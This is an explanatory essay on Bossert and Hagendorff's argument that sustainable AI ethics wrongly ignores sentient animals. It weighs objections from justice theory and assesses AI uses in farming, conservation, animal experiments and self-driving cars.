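# Bossert and Hagendorff on Why Animals Matter for Sustainable AI

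## What is sustainable AI, and what did Bossert and Hagendorff find missing from it?

Sustainable AI is a field of research and policy about how artificial intelligence affects the environment and society, now and for later generations. In *The ethics of sustainable AI*, published in *Sustainable Development* in 2023, Bossert and Hagendorff argue that the field has wrongly left animals out. They reason that sustainability rests on justice within and between generations, and that justice covers animals as well as people, so using AI to keep animal farming going is not sustainable.

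Leonie Bossert was then an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, and Thilo Hagendorff worked there and at the University of Stuttgart. They had written together about animals in AI ethics in 2021, and Bossert had argued for including animals in sustainable development in a 2022 German book. Their nine-page paper, which the journal accepted in May 2023, combines the two subjects. They use "animals" to mean sentient nonhuman animals, those able to feel.

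The subtitle is "Why animals (should) matter for a sustainable use of AI". Bossert and Hagendorff do not explain the brackets, but the paper makes two arguments that fit the subtitle read without and with "should". The first is that animals already matter to sustainability on purely human grounds, because livestock farming drives climate change, deforestation and outbreaks of disease, all of which harm people. The second is that animals should also matter for their own sake, which most writers on sustainable AI overlook. A reader who rejects this ethical claim can still accept part of the case against animal farming.

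### Sustainable development and the two sides of sustainable AI

The usual definition of sustainable development comes from the United Nations' *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Development is sustainable if it meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The commissioners gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor. They also argued that anyone who cares about fairness between generations must, to be consistent, care about fairness within each generation. Philosophers call these inter- and intragenerational justice, and Bossert and Hagendorff take them together as the moral foundation of sustainable development. They use "sustainable development" and "sustainability" interchangeably.

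Van Wynsberghe (2021), in *Sustainable AI*, distinguished two meanings of the term, and most later authors use her distinction. *AI for sustainability* is the use of AI to serve sustainability goals. Her example is clean energy, where machine learning might help bring electricity to some of the roughly 600 million people who lacked it. *The sustainability of AI* concerns the harm done by building and running AI systems, such as the carbon emissions from training. She cites a 2019 estimate that developing a single language model could emit about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, still present AI both as a help to sustainability and as unsustainable in itself.

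For Bossert and Hagendorff, the distinction determines what an assessor has to examine. Someone who measures only a system's own footprint can ignore where its owners use it, but someone who asks whether the system serves sustainability has to consider this, since a low-energy program may serve an unsustainable industry. Their argument is about how AI is used, so it belongs with AI for sustainability.

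### Whose interests count

The distinction leaves open whose needs are at stake. Anthropocentrism is the moral view that only human interests count for their own sake. An anthropocentrist can still protect a forest or a herd, but only for what it does for people. In philosophical terms, the forest has instrumental value but no intrinsic value. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards*, call this the strong form. They distinguish it from a moderate form, in which nonhumans count for their own sake but less than humans do. Bossert and Hagendorff criticize the strong form.

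Bossert and Hagendorff are sentientists, meaning they hold that every being able to feel pain or pleasure counts morally for its own sake. Ecocentrism, by contrast, places intrinsic value in ecosystems. An ecocentrist can be content with a thriving wetland in which many individual animals fare badly, whereas a sentientist has to care how each animal fares and values the wetland for what it gives them. Surveys of the field often group animals, species and ecosystems together as "nonhumans", which makes their figures harder to use than they look.

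Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight than similar interests of others merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Bossert and Hagendorff quote, defined it more narrowly as a bias towards one's own species. The broader definition also covers a person who minds a dog's suffering more than a pig's.

### The diagnosis

Bossert and Hagendorff find AI ethics almost entirely human-centred. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want, consider only human interests. Writers of ethical guidelines have settled on a familiar list of principles: fairness, transparency, avoiding harm, accountability, privacy, autonomy, well-being and sustainability. To Bossert and Hagendorff, only transparency, accountability and privacy seem to concern humans exclusively. The other five could also apply to animals, which AI systems affect through farm technology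 and, as a 2022 study co-authored by Hagendorff found, through biased models.

Writers on sustainable AI do discuss animals and ecosystems, but according to Bossert and Hagendorff, they do so only because nature benefits people now and should remain available to people later.

This mostly fits the Brundtland commission, from which the field takes its definition. The commissioners made the satisfaction of human needs and aspirations the major objective of development. They wanted to conserve species because each loss narrows the options of future generations, for instance by removing sources of medicines and of genes for better crops. But their United Nations report also says that the case for conservation should not rest on development goals alone, and it appeals to a "moral obligation to other living beings", so "one reason only" is an overstatement. The commissioners apparently gave this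 obligation little weight where food was concerned, since four paragraphs later they recommend producing more fish under controlled conditions. When Bossert and Hagendorff quote the definition in their introduction, they insert the words "of humans" after "future generations", which is a fair gloss on what the commissioners had in mind.

### Was there a gap to fill?

Bossert and Hagendorff name three earlier works on sustainable AI that are at least open to a wider view, the only ones they know of. They say that none of the three argues in detail for including animals.

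A 2022 article by Larissa Bolte, Tijs Vandemeulebroucke and Aimee van Wynsberghe, reprinted in *Towards the Sustainability of AI* (van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023), examines a German policy report that sets out thirteen criteria for sustainable AI. The report defines ecological sustainability as safeguarding humanity's scope for action. Bolte and colleagues call that view "distinctly anthropocentric", but their complaint is mainly about coherence. If ecology matters only for people, it is unclear why ecological sustainability should be a separate aim from social sustainability, or what there would be to balance between them. They propose instead that sustainability means maintaining complex systems made of organisms, technologies and institutions, and they want AI policy to give a voice to those it usually ignores, including natural environments.

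The article explicitly leaves the question of which systems deserve upkeep to later work. Its account gives no way to judge whether a cattle farm, for example, is a system worth maintaining. Bossert and Hagendorff are therefore right that the article leaves room for animals but does not develop the point.

Their description of the other outside authors is less accurate. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper of 2021, announce an argument for a long-term, non-anthropocentric conception of sustainability. Bossert and Hagendorff credit them with showing the urgency of such a view but deny that they offer an argument for including animals. The argument is short, but it exists, and it goes roughly like this:

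1. Humans are members of the animal kingdom and part of nature.
2. The attributes that matter morally, such as the drive to live and flourish or the capacity for pleasure and pain, are not unique to humans.
3. There is no sound moral reason to deny intrinsic value to every nonhuman.
4. Sustainability should therefore mean sustaining some nonhumans for their own sake.

The weak spot is the word "some", because Owe and Baum leave open which nonhumans count. They offer sentient animals, ecosystems, biodiversity and possibly sentient AI systems as candidates, and admit that they disagree with each other. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and value only ecosystems. The gap was real but narrower than Bossert and Hagendorff put it. Sustainable AI lacked a detailed argument for sentient animals in particular, drawn from the justice on which sustainability itself rests.

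The two papers also differ on what follows from extending sustainability beyond humans. Owe and Baum look to the very distant future, when the Sun will have made Earth uninhabitable and only a spacefaring civilization could keep earthly life going. They observe that, on that timescale, human-centred and wider views of sustainability can both recommend keeping civilization intact. For Bossert and Hagendorff, counting animals changes how we should judge an industry that exists now.

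The field was also not quite as empty as Bossert and Hagendorff suggest when they say they know of no further contributions. In September 2021, Owe and Baum had surveyed the literature by taking the first ten pages of two Google Scholar searches and keeping 82 relevant publications. Of these, 56 treated only humans as valuable for their own sake, 10 included nonhumans too, and 16 were too vague to classify. One of the ten defines smart cities as requiring good outcomes for "all humans and non-humans". That phrase is hardly an ethical argument, and the nonhumans in Owe and Baum's tally are things like species, biodiversity and the planet, with no mention of individual animals.

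The line between "open" and "closed" authors is uncertain. Bossert and Hagendorff classify van Wynsberghe's 2021 paper as open, but Owe and Baum read it as suggesting an anthropocentric view because she defines sustainable development in Brundtland's terms.

### Does the diagnosis still hold?

A later review by Rigley and colleagues examined 146 AI ethics standards issued between 2011 and 2021 by governments, companies, professional bodies and others. All of them showed concern for humans, and 26% showed concern for nonhumans. In the standards' core principles, humans appeared more than three times as often as nonhumans (69% against 20%). About 27% of the standards were explicitly "human-centred" or used an equivalent phrase, and none of these had a core principle devoted to nonhumans alone.

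The reviewers reached 26% by counting any concern for nonhumans anywhere in a document, including concern for the environment. One guide to automated driving qualified because its authors listed natural landscapes among the conditions a vehicle must cope with. The share of standards whose authors cared about animals for the animals' sake must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

More recently, Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) reviewed research papers on AI's environmental impact in *The ethics in sustainable AI*. They searched the Scopus database on 4 March 2024, had two reviewers independently screen 742 English-language records, and analysed 92 papers in depth. They examined how authors framed the problem, whom they held responsible, what they proposed and which moral commitments they gave. Only 17 papers named explicit ethical principles. Eleven of those appealed to justice, fairness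 or equity, and three to a utilitarian weighing of benefits and harms. Two papers explicitly opposed anthropocentric accounts of justice, and both started from the environment rather than from animals. The reviewers found that ethical reasoning across the 92 papers was mostly human-centred and treated the environment as a resource for human well-being.

This supports Bossert and Hagendorff, but the 75 papers without explicit ethical principles are better evidence that the field rarely gives moral reasons than that it believes only humans count. An engineer who proposes a more efficient way to train a model without naming an ethical principle has not defended that view. The stronger evidence for Bossert and Hagendorff comes from the few papers that do give moral reasons, because so few of them question the human-centred starting point.

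The review also covers only half of the debate. Kudina and colleagues studied the sustainability of AI and screened out papers about using AI for sustainability. The excluded half would include work on farms, wildlife or transport, as well as Bossert and Hagendorff's own argument. The review relied on one database, and Kudina and colleagues acknowledge that they may have under-represented philosophy. The literature is also growing fast. The same search returned 761 documents in March 2024 and 2,144 in September 2025. Bossert and Hagendorff's diagnosis looks sound for research on AI's own footprint up to early 2024. For AI for sustainability, the best count available to test it is still Owe and Baum's from 2021, which predates Bossert and Hagendorff's paper.

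## Why should sustainability count animals for their own sake?

The first of Bossert and Hagendorff's two arguments against animal farming appeals only to human interests. They point to climate change, deforestation, disease, and the pollution of water and soil by manure, hormones and antibiotics. They also cite research linking slaughterhouse work to domestic violence. They therefore consider the industry unsustainable even if only humans count.

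### The case from human interests

The climate part of this case holds up, though estimates vary. In *Pathways towards lower emissions* (2023), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated that livestock systems emitted the equivalent of 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015, about 12% of all human-caused emissions. Farming Portal, an agricultural news site, reports FAO's projection of nearly 9.1 billion tonnes by 2050 if demand grows and producers become no more efficient. Slides from EAAP, a European federation of animal scientists, give shares between 11.2% and 14.8% for successive versions of FAO's model. The lowest figure is the most recent, but the versions use different base years and accounting rules, so the figures don't show that farming became cleaner. Climate Home News, in *FAO draft report backs growth of livestock industry despite emissions*, reported that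 academics and current and former FAO officials had accused the agency of pro-industry bias.

Bossert and Hagendorff write that humanity has crossed two planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists expect the Earth to remain stable, and that one of these concerns the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles. That count was out of date when they published it. The broadcaster DW gives the count as three in 2009, four by 2015 and six in 2023, and according to Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), it is now seven out of nine. The higher count helps their case a little, since the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) names food production and consumption as dominant drivers of the damage in *In harmony with the planet* (2025), but that covers all food, including crops that people eat directly. For disease, Bossert and Hagendorff cite a 2020 UN report and do not estimate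 the risk.

This first argument, which considers only people's interests, would be much weaker if technical remedies reduced the damage. FAO's proposed remedies, which Climate Adaptation Platform lists in *FAO Shares Climate Adaptation Guide to Lower Livestock Emissions*, include healthier animals, better breeding and less wasted food. Bossert and Hagendorff think the evidence favours a smaller industry instead. Someone who cared only about people might also replace beef with chicken, which causes lower emissions per kilogram but requires farmers to raise and kill far more animals for the same amount of meat.

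### The argument from justice

Bossert and Hagendorff intend their second argument to hold even if emissions fall. They do not number its steps, but it runs as follows:

1. Sustainability rests on justice within and between generations.
2. To apply justice, we need a theory of distribution, about who should get what and how, and a theory of the good life, about what the recipients need.
3. Both kinds of theory apply to sentient animals.
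4. Sustainability therefore covers sentient animals.
5. It is unjust to treat beings to whom we owe justice merely as products for sale.
6. Animal farming treats animals in this way.
7. Animal farming is therefore unsustainable, even if its emissions fall.

Bossert and Hagendorff also argue more simply that any decision affecting beings with interests should take those interests into account, and that sustainability policy affects animals. A policymaker who accepted only this argument might still balance animal welfare against sustainability, whereas the longer argument makes animal welfare part of sustainability.

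Step 3 needs the most defence, because a being can matter morally without having a claim to justice. Almost everyone agrees that kicking a dog is wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (Battaglia, 2026) explains that Kant thought cruelty to animals was bad because it degrades the person who commits it, not because it wrongs the animal. John Rawls also condemned such cruelty but did not consider it a matter of justice, which he reserved for "moral persons". Martha Nussbaum holds that animals are entitled not to be treated this way.

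Pepper (2018), in *Delimiting Justice*, explains why it matters whether animals have claims of justice. Justice concerns rights that one party holds against another and that institutions have at least some reason to enforce. A friend who has promised to come to your birthday party owes it to you to turn up, but the state should not force them to. If animals have claims of justice, whoever mistreats them wrongs the animals themselves, and the law has some reason to step in. We can then judge the rules of a whole industry as well as the conduct of individual farmers.

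### Must a being reason to have a claim to justice?

The British political theorist Brian Barry thought it uncontroversial that we can act wrongly towards animals, but he denied that we can treat them unjustly. In his essay *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, Barry (1999) notes that his wide conception of justice "rules out obligations to non-human animals". Garner (2012) reports in *Much Ado About Nothing?* that Barry excluded animals because he thought justice holds only between creatures "regarded as moral equals". According to a teaching outline of the essay, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, Barry starts from the fundamental equality of human beings, which covers future people because it does not depend on when someone lives. Barry therefore accepts step 1 and still excludes animals. Bossert and Hagendorff do not discuss him, although his is probably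 the position they most need to defeat.

Bossert and Hagendorff do answer a related view, that justice is something rational beings owe only to each other. Taken strictly, this would exclude babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities as well as animals. Its defenders usually add a "kind" argument to include all humans. They say we owe babies justice because babies, unlike pigs, are the same kind of being as a typical rational adult.

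Bossert and Hagendorff's reply depends on what "kind" means. If it means natural endowment, they ask why high cognitive ability should count as more natural than low ability, since both occur in human reproduction without interference. If it means what is normal, they object to making one type of human the standard and treating everyone else as a deviation. If it means species, they call the argument speciesist and mostly rely on other animal ethicists to explain what is wrong with speciesism. They also mention potential but don't answer it separately. An easy answer is that most babies will learn to reason, but some people never will, and we still owe them justice.

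Their best point is that acting justly and receiving justice are different things. A person has to be able to reason to take responsibility or work out fair principles, but it does not follow that only those who can reason have claims on the rest of us. Barry would also have to explain what makes all humans moral equals without appealing either to reason or simply to species.

Sustainability gives another reason to doubt the view, held by some philosophers, that justice depends on cooperation or exchange, though Bossert and Hagendorff do not use it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes, people who never live at the same time cannot cooperate or repay each other. Anyone who grounds sustainability in justice between generations therefore cannot make direct exchange a condition of justice. This argument does not refute the view that justice depends on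 rationality, since future people will be able to reason.

### Is there a positive reason to include animals?

Even if every argument for excluding animals from sustainability fails, including them still requires a reason. This objection does not come from a published critic, but it is serious because Bossert and Hagendorff spend most of their defence of step 3 on the arguments for exclusion. They do point to two theories that could supply such a reason.

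One argument extends Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Later philosophers also hide the choosers' species. Someone who might turn out to be a hen has good reason to reject battery cages. According to Garner, Barry once thought this could work, and asked why a monkey or a dog should not have a representative behind the veil if a day-old infant can. But hiding species assumes that species should make no difference, which is the point in dispute. Barry later preferred a contract without a veil, in which people know who they are and each can veto a principle on reasonable grounds. Garner argues that animals would then be protected only as far as humans happened to care about them, and that agribusiness could block reform. Bossert and Hagendorff mention the Rawlsian extensions in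 a footnote to show that even unpromising theories can be extended to animals, though this does not show that they must be.

They put more weight on Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges a society by what each individual is actually able to do and be. Its list of important capabilities serves as a theory of the good life, and its demand that everyone reach a decent level of them serves as a theory of distribution. For animals, the list depends on how members of their species live. Pigs root in the soil, seek company and build nests before giving birth. A sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in can do none of these properly, even if she is well fed and healthy. On Nussbaum's approach, the farmer is denying her something that justice requires.

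The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, whom Pepper quotes, gives the clearest answer to why a sow's way of life should give her a claim on anyone. He argues that all beings with interests have rights, and all sentient beings have interests, so all sentient beings have rights. If justice protects enforceable rights, animals can then qualify. The argument assumes that rights exist to protect interests. Some philosophers think they exist to protect choices, but that would exclude babies as well as animals. Cochrane's argument is therefore a good way to repair step 3, at least for readers who want justice to cover every human being.

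### Is "sustainability" the right concept?

A critic could accept that we owe justice to pigs and still reject step 4. In the ordinary sense of the word, a pig farm that could run for a thousand years is sustainable, however badly it treats the pigs. Owe and Baum made a version of this point in 2021, though not against Bossert and Hagendorff. They write that sustainability is "not an inherently ethical concept". For example, a sprinter runs at an unsustainable speed and does nothing wrong. They add that justice among people alive today often has little bearing on whether later generations can sustain themselves.

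The best reply is that the Brundtland definition already departs from the ordinary meaning of "sustainable". If an industry could last forever by keeping its workers poor, the commissioners could hardly have called it sustainable development, since they also wanted fairness within each generation. Someone who agrees with them cannot dismiss harm to living animals just because it does not threaten the future. The critic has to argue that animals have no claim to justice, which means disputing step 3. This reply will not persuade anyone who uses "sustainable" the way Owe and Baum do in their sprinter example. Bossert and Hagendorff partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that justice may not be the most convincing foundation for sustainability.

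Their remarks on social sustainability make extending sustainability to animals for their own sake seem less odd. Policymakers commonly separate ecological from social sustainability and put animals under the first, so a farmed hen counts mainly for its environmental effects, such as the manure it produces. Bossert and Hagendorff argue that domesticated animals also belong under social sustainability because they live in human societies, whatever political status they should have. They add that domesticated animals far outnumber wild ones, which is wrong if wild fish count, but their argument doesn't depend on this claim.

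### Farming, conflicts of interest and future animals

Bossert and Hagendorff mostly assert steps 5 and 6. They say that having a claim to justice is incompatible with "being treated merely as a sellable product". In a footnote, they acknowledge that some farmers would deny treating their animals this way, but they leave that discussion for elsewhere. The farmers' objection is worth considering, because employers can justly buy labour if they also respect the worker. A dairy farmer who gives her cows pasture, company and veterinary care might say that she does something similar.

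She would have to explain the slaughter. Workers can resign, and no employer may kill a worker whose output drops. If a cow's interest in staying alive is strong enough to give her a right to life, good care does not excuse killing her. But Bossert and Hagendorff establish only interests in avoiding pain and feeling positive emotions, and a pleasant life with a painless death might satisfy both. Their argument is strong against farms that frustrate animals' basic needs, but they need another premise about killing to condemn all animal farming.

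Bossert and Hagendorff also give no rule for conflicts between interests. A family of herders in a dry region, for example, may depend on its goats for food. They admit in a footnote that ethics needs principles for such cases, but reply that disputes among humans raise the same problem and nobody proposes to leave some humans out as a result. That is a fair defence of counting animals, but it does not resolve the herders' case. Pepper points out that stronger demands of justice can override a duty of justice.

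Barry's essay offers a partial rule that vital interests come before trivial ones, though he meant it only for humans. If we extend it to animals, a pig's basic needs outweigh a shopper's taste for bacon. The herders and their goats both have vital interests at stake, so the rule does not settle their case. More recent work has not settled it either. In *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) follow Rawls in proposing that AI should bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. They ask whether this should include the least advantaged species but leave the question open.

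Another difficulty, not drawn from the published debate, is that Bossert and Hagendorff say little about future generations of animals, even though justice between generations is half of the foundation in step 1. The idea is simple enough for wild animals, since later elephants will need habitat and a tolerable climate. But future farm animals will exist only if farmers breed them, and if farmers stop, there will be no later chickens to wrong. The most we can owe them is probably that breeders, if they create animals, do not create them for lives that are bound to go badly. The case against farming therefore rests mainly on justice to animals already alive, and justice between generations, which most people associate with sustainability, adds less than the paper's framing suggests.

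### Plants, ecosystems and relationships

Other critics think sentientism is too narrow. The philosopher Val Plumwood, whom Pepper quotes, objected that a boundary at sentience "still leaves far too much outside". Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok argue in *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI ethics should start from the whole biosphere, meaning all the ecosystems that support life. They object that sustainable AI still treats the living world as material for humans to manage. Extending justice to animals would not by itself change that attitude.

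Pepper thinks those who want justice for plants and ecosystems have yet to explain how something that cannot experience anything could have rights. If plants had a right to life, we would wrong them whenever we ate them. We can still have duties to protect a forest, and pass laws to protect it, because justice is only one part of morality. But she also warns sentientists that showing a forest has no interests of the relevant kind proves only that it has no rights based on interests, and rights might have some other basis. Bossert and Hagendorff give good reasons to include sentient animals, but they do not prove that justice is owed only to sentient beings.

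Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, object to basing moral standing on properties such as sentience. They think such tests limit moral concern to a narrow group, and they look to relationships instead. Bossert and Hagendorff also appeal to a relationship when they argue that domesticated animals belong to human society, but they put sentience first. Putting sentience first has an advantage for farm animals. People love their dogs and eat pigs, so if standing depended on existing relationships, pigs would have less of it only because of how people treat them. A relational ethicist can answer that we should criticize and change our relationship with pigs, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with that relationship without mentioning what pigs can feel.

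## Which uses of AI are sustainable if animals count?

Bossert and Hagendorff consider both an AI system's own footprint and the field in which people use it. They ask whether that use helps animals get what justice requires or helps someone deny it to them. Their verdicts follow this pattern, though they don't set it out as a formal test.

### Farms, fish cages and zoos

Farmers use AI mostly to watch their animals. Cameras recognise individual animals, track them around the barn and measure how fast they fatten. Other systems automatically check pigs for signs of illness. In poultry houses, robots collect the eggs that hens lay on the floor instead of in nest boxes. Robotic vehicles drive among broilers, chickens raised for meat, to make them move so that they turn feed into weight more efficiently. On fish farms, echo sounders detect when caged fish are swimming near the surface, so the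 operator knows when to feed them.

Bossert and Hagendorff do not consider any of this a sustainable use of AI. They accept that such tools might reduce the industry's emissions and its use of land and water, but the animals would still be products for sale.

An example shows how this differs from an ordinary environmental objection. Suppose a country's pig farms emit 10 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, then install a monitoring system that cuts emissions per kilogram of meat by 15%. Pork becomes cheaper, people buy more, and output rises by 25%. Total emissions are now 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.0625 times the old figure, or 10.625 million tonnes. Economists call this a rebound effect. Total emissions rise whenever output grows by more than about 17.6%, since 1 ÷ 0.85 is roughly 1.176.

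If output stays constant, emissions fall by 15%, to 8.5 million tonnes, and someone who cared only about the climate should welcome the system. Bossert and Hagendorff would still reject it, because farmers would raise roughly the same number of pigs in the same barns and send them to the same slaughterhouses. If the system also prevented some early deaths, farmers would need slightly fewer pigs to produce the same amount of meat. That would be a gain, but it would not change how farmers treat the rest.

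Bossert and Hagendorff also call AI in zoos and other animal entertainment unsustainable as long as it perpetuates the exploitation of the animals. That would rule out software for scheduling dolphin shows, but it might allow software that helps a vet treat an elephant who can't return to the wild, although they do not discuss such a case. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, warn that smart devices meant to help zoo animals by keeping them busy may also make them addicted or aggressive.

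### Does farm AI make animals' lives better?

The best argument against the verdict on farms is that people will keep farming animals for a long time, whatever ethicists say. If a sensor can spare a cow weeks of pain, it seems perverse to oppose the sensor because the farm is unjust.

AI monitoring could greatly benefit farmed animals. According to *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, a review from August 2026, researchers often estimate that 20–30% of cows in commercial dairy herds are lame, a condition strongly associated with chronic pain. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, note that AI can monitor large numbers of animals for coughing and lameness around the clock, which no farmer could feasibly do. They add that this helps the animals only if a person or an automated system acts on the findings.

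It is less clear whether animals on working farms have benefited. In 2023, Coghlan and Parker thought that the real-world accuracy and benefits of automated welfare monitoring were largely unestablished. Recent reviews have done little to change that assessment. *Smart Animal Welfare*, also from August 2026, still describes less disease and earlier treatment as potential benefits.

The most useful recent evidence comes from Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*. Precision livestock farming means continuous automated monitoring. From 1,386 records, they selected 144 studies, which most often measured body surface temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. None explicitly used the technology to investigate antimicrobial use or the relationship between animals and their keepers.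 The lack of research on antimicrobial use is a serious gap, because a fall in drug use would be one sign that early detection keeps animals healthier. Studies of housing and management were also relatively scarce. Housing includes stocking density, which researchers would have to track to find out whether monitoring leads to crowding.

Pastorelli and colleagues may have missed relevant farm trials in their review because they searched only one database and excluded studies without non-invasive physiological measurements.

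One study on commercial farms tested OpticFlock, a camera system for chicken flocks. Faunalytics' *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers* reports that it can give early warning of flocks at risk of later welfare problems. But the study was not randomised, and incomplete records left only 34 flocks from the American farm, 14 fewer than planned. The system assesses the flock as a whole, so it could miss a few suffering birds in a flock that looks healthy. Its warnings improve welfare only if the farmer acts on them.

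Critics worry that the same tools will entrench intensive farming. The magazine Nautilus explained in December 2025 that faster detection shortens the time animals spend ill before the farmer cures or culls them. It also lowers the risk of a costly, unnoticed outbreak, so companies can crowd more animals into each shed. Coghlan and Parker fear that this would "lock in" the harms of industrial farming.

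The commercial incentives make this worry plausible. Berckmans (2026), in *Precision livestock farming*, argues for continuous monitoring partly by linking animal welfare to how efficiently a farm turns feed into meat, milk and eggs. He is partly right, since a sick chicken grows slowly. But an animal can be productive and miserable, and then the farmer has no financial reason to help it. The University of Oxford's *Smart farming & artificial intelligence* acknowledges that where welfare technology does not pay for itself, farmers will need some other reason to buy it.

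None of this proves that monitoring causes crowding. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare*, a 2025 review, blames cost-cutting and large flocks for worse welfare and says that these pressures, along with a shortage of workers, drove farms to adopt smart tools. That is evidence that intensive farming encourages monitoring, but not that monitoring makes farming more intensive. To test whether it does, researchers would have to follow similar farms with and without the tools for several years and record illness, stocking density and herd size.

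Both sides could also be right. In the invented example, suppose monitoring cuts the days of illness per pig by 15% while the number of pigs rises by 25%. The average pig is better off, but total days of illness rise by 6.25%.

Bossert and Hagendorff's conclusion about farms is easier to defend if we read it narrowly. They conclude that nobody can promote farm AI in the name of sustainable development, but they do not say that a farmer who already has lame cows should refuse a lameness detector. The detector could help the cows even if farming them is unjust, just as a prison doctor can help a wrongly convicted man. Whether farm AI counts as sustainable matters more when a government decides which sustainable AI projects to fund. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up the development of plant-based meat substitutes, which would fit the case for a smaller livestock industry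 much better.

### Conservation and animal experiments

Bossert and Hagendorff think AI used to protect wild animals may be central to sustainable AI. Their examples include the Elephant Listening Project and TrailGuard AI. They acknowledge that such projects aim to protect species, but say individual animals benefit too.

That is often true, as when rangers save an elephant from poachers. But conservationists also kill animals, so conservation is too broad to judge as a whole. Coghlan and Parker describe AI systems that recognise "feral" animals and trap them or spray them with poison to protect endangered ones. A sentientist has to count the poisoned animals too. Bossert and Hagendorff have no rule for conflicts between animals' interests, so they can't say whether such a system is sustainable.

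People can also use tracking data to find and kill animals. Poachers in South African game parks have tried to hack the devices that rangers use to follow endangered animals. In 2015, the government of Western Australia issued a kill order for a great white shark. The government knew the shark was there only because scientists had tagged it.

In a footnote, Bossert and Hagendorff say AI has strong potential to replace many of the animals still used in invasive experiments. By their criterion, a program that predicts whether a chemical is toxic, and so makes a test on rabbits unnecessary, should count as sustainable. But Coghlan and Parker point out that AI may also help companies design many more drugs and vaccines, which they would then have to test on animals to get approval. Whether a system counts as sustainable should therefore depend on whether it reduces the number of animals in laboratories,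 which its developers may not know in advance.

### Cars and buses

Self-driving cars are the hardest case in the paper. Bossert and Hagendorff expect them to kill far fewer animals than human drivers do, but they consider private cars a rather unsustainable way to get around, regardless of what happens to animals. They would accept self-driving cars as a sustainable use of AI on three conditions:

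- The cars make enormous cuts in carbon dioxide emissions possible.
- They run on renewable energy.
- Manufacturers produce the lithium batteries in as environmentally and socially acceptable a way as possible.

Even then, Bossert and Hagendorff doubt that self-driving cars are sustainable. Making cars takes a lot of energy and materials, and cars that each carry one person clog up cities where affordable housing is already scarce. Self-driving public transport would also kill fewer animals, and they say we can "probably" consider it sustainable.

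The benefit to animals is less certain than Bossert and Hagendorff assume. Coghlan and Parker note that manufacturers could program cars to ignore birds, lizards and rabbits for the sake of speed. When Volvo tested its technology in Australia, a system trained in the northern hemisphere misjudged kangaroos because of the way they hop. A fourth condition should require manufacturers to train their vehicles, including buses, to detect and avoid animals.

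Better sensors also make it harder to excuse the deaths. A human driver who hits a hedgehog can often say there was no time to react, but a company has no such excuse if its cameras could have spotted the hedgehog and it chose not to train the system to brake. Still, there must be some limit to what a car should do to avoid animals, and Bossert and Hagendorff do not say where it lies. During a mass migration, for example, crabs can cover a road so densely that a car could avoid them only by staying still, and few people would buy a car that did so.

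Bossert and Hagendorff also seem to treat cars and farms inconsistently. They regard both industries as unsustainable and think AI could cut emissions in both. The difference, they say, is that self-driving benefits animals instead of harming them. But Coghlan and Parker (2024) point out in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* that human-driven cars kill many millions of animals a year, and a self-driving car helps animals only by doing less of this harm. A camera that catches lameness early on a farm also reduces harm, so if reducing harm counts as a benefit of self-driving cars, it should count as a benefit of the camera too.

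A better defence is that driving does not require anyone to hurt animals. A perfect self-driving car would get its passengers to work without ever hitting a deer, whereas even a perfect pig farm has to send its pigs to slaughter. This difference would justify different verdicts, but for farms that otherwise treat their animals well, the defence depends on killing them being unjust, which Bossert and Hagendorff have not established.

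Total numbers matter for cars as well. If self-driving makes travel easier and people drive much further, cars could kill fewer animals per kilometre but more in total. None of the three conditions would cover this rebound in deaths, though the first would cover a similar one in emissions.

### What about the harm from building AI?

Bossert and Hagendorff say little about how data centres and mines affect wild animals. In a footnote, they acknowledge that someone needs to weigh the benefit of fewer road deaths against the harm that producing self-driving cars and AI does to people and animals, but they leave this to others. The omission is surprising in a paper about counting animals for their own sake, since a monkey who loses her forest to a mine deserves as much consideration as one protected by a conservation camera.

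Coghlan and Parker offer a way to keep track of such effects. They adapt a scheme by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser and sort the ways AI can harm animals into five types:

1. Intentional harm that is illegal or that society condemns, as when poachers use drones to find their targets.
2. Intentional harm that is legal or that society accepts, as when monitoring allows farmers to confine animals more tightly.
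3. Unintentional direct harm, as when an automated feeder malfunctions.
4. Unintentional indirect harm, for example through damage to habitats or, as with biased language models, through people's attitudes to animals.
5. Foregone benefits, as when nobody funds AI for treating sick wild animals.

The fourth type covers most of what is missing from Bossert and Hagendorff. It includes rare earth mining, data centres' energy and water use, undersea cables and electronic waste. Coghlan and Parker argue that these eventually do profound damage to habitats, though they do not estimate how many animals suffer as a result. It also includes a loss of contact between farmers and their animals. A farmer who relies on a screen may stop noticing what an individual cow needs, and animals who rarely see people may find visits more stressful.

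Coghlan and Parker's scheme is good for finding harms but does not rank them. They deliberately leave open how much animals matter, so that people who disagree about this can still use the scheme. A regulator could use it to discover that a barn camera lets farmers confine animals more tightly, but would need something like the argument from justice to conclude that nobody should call the camera sustainable.

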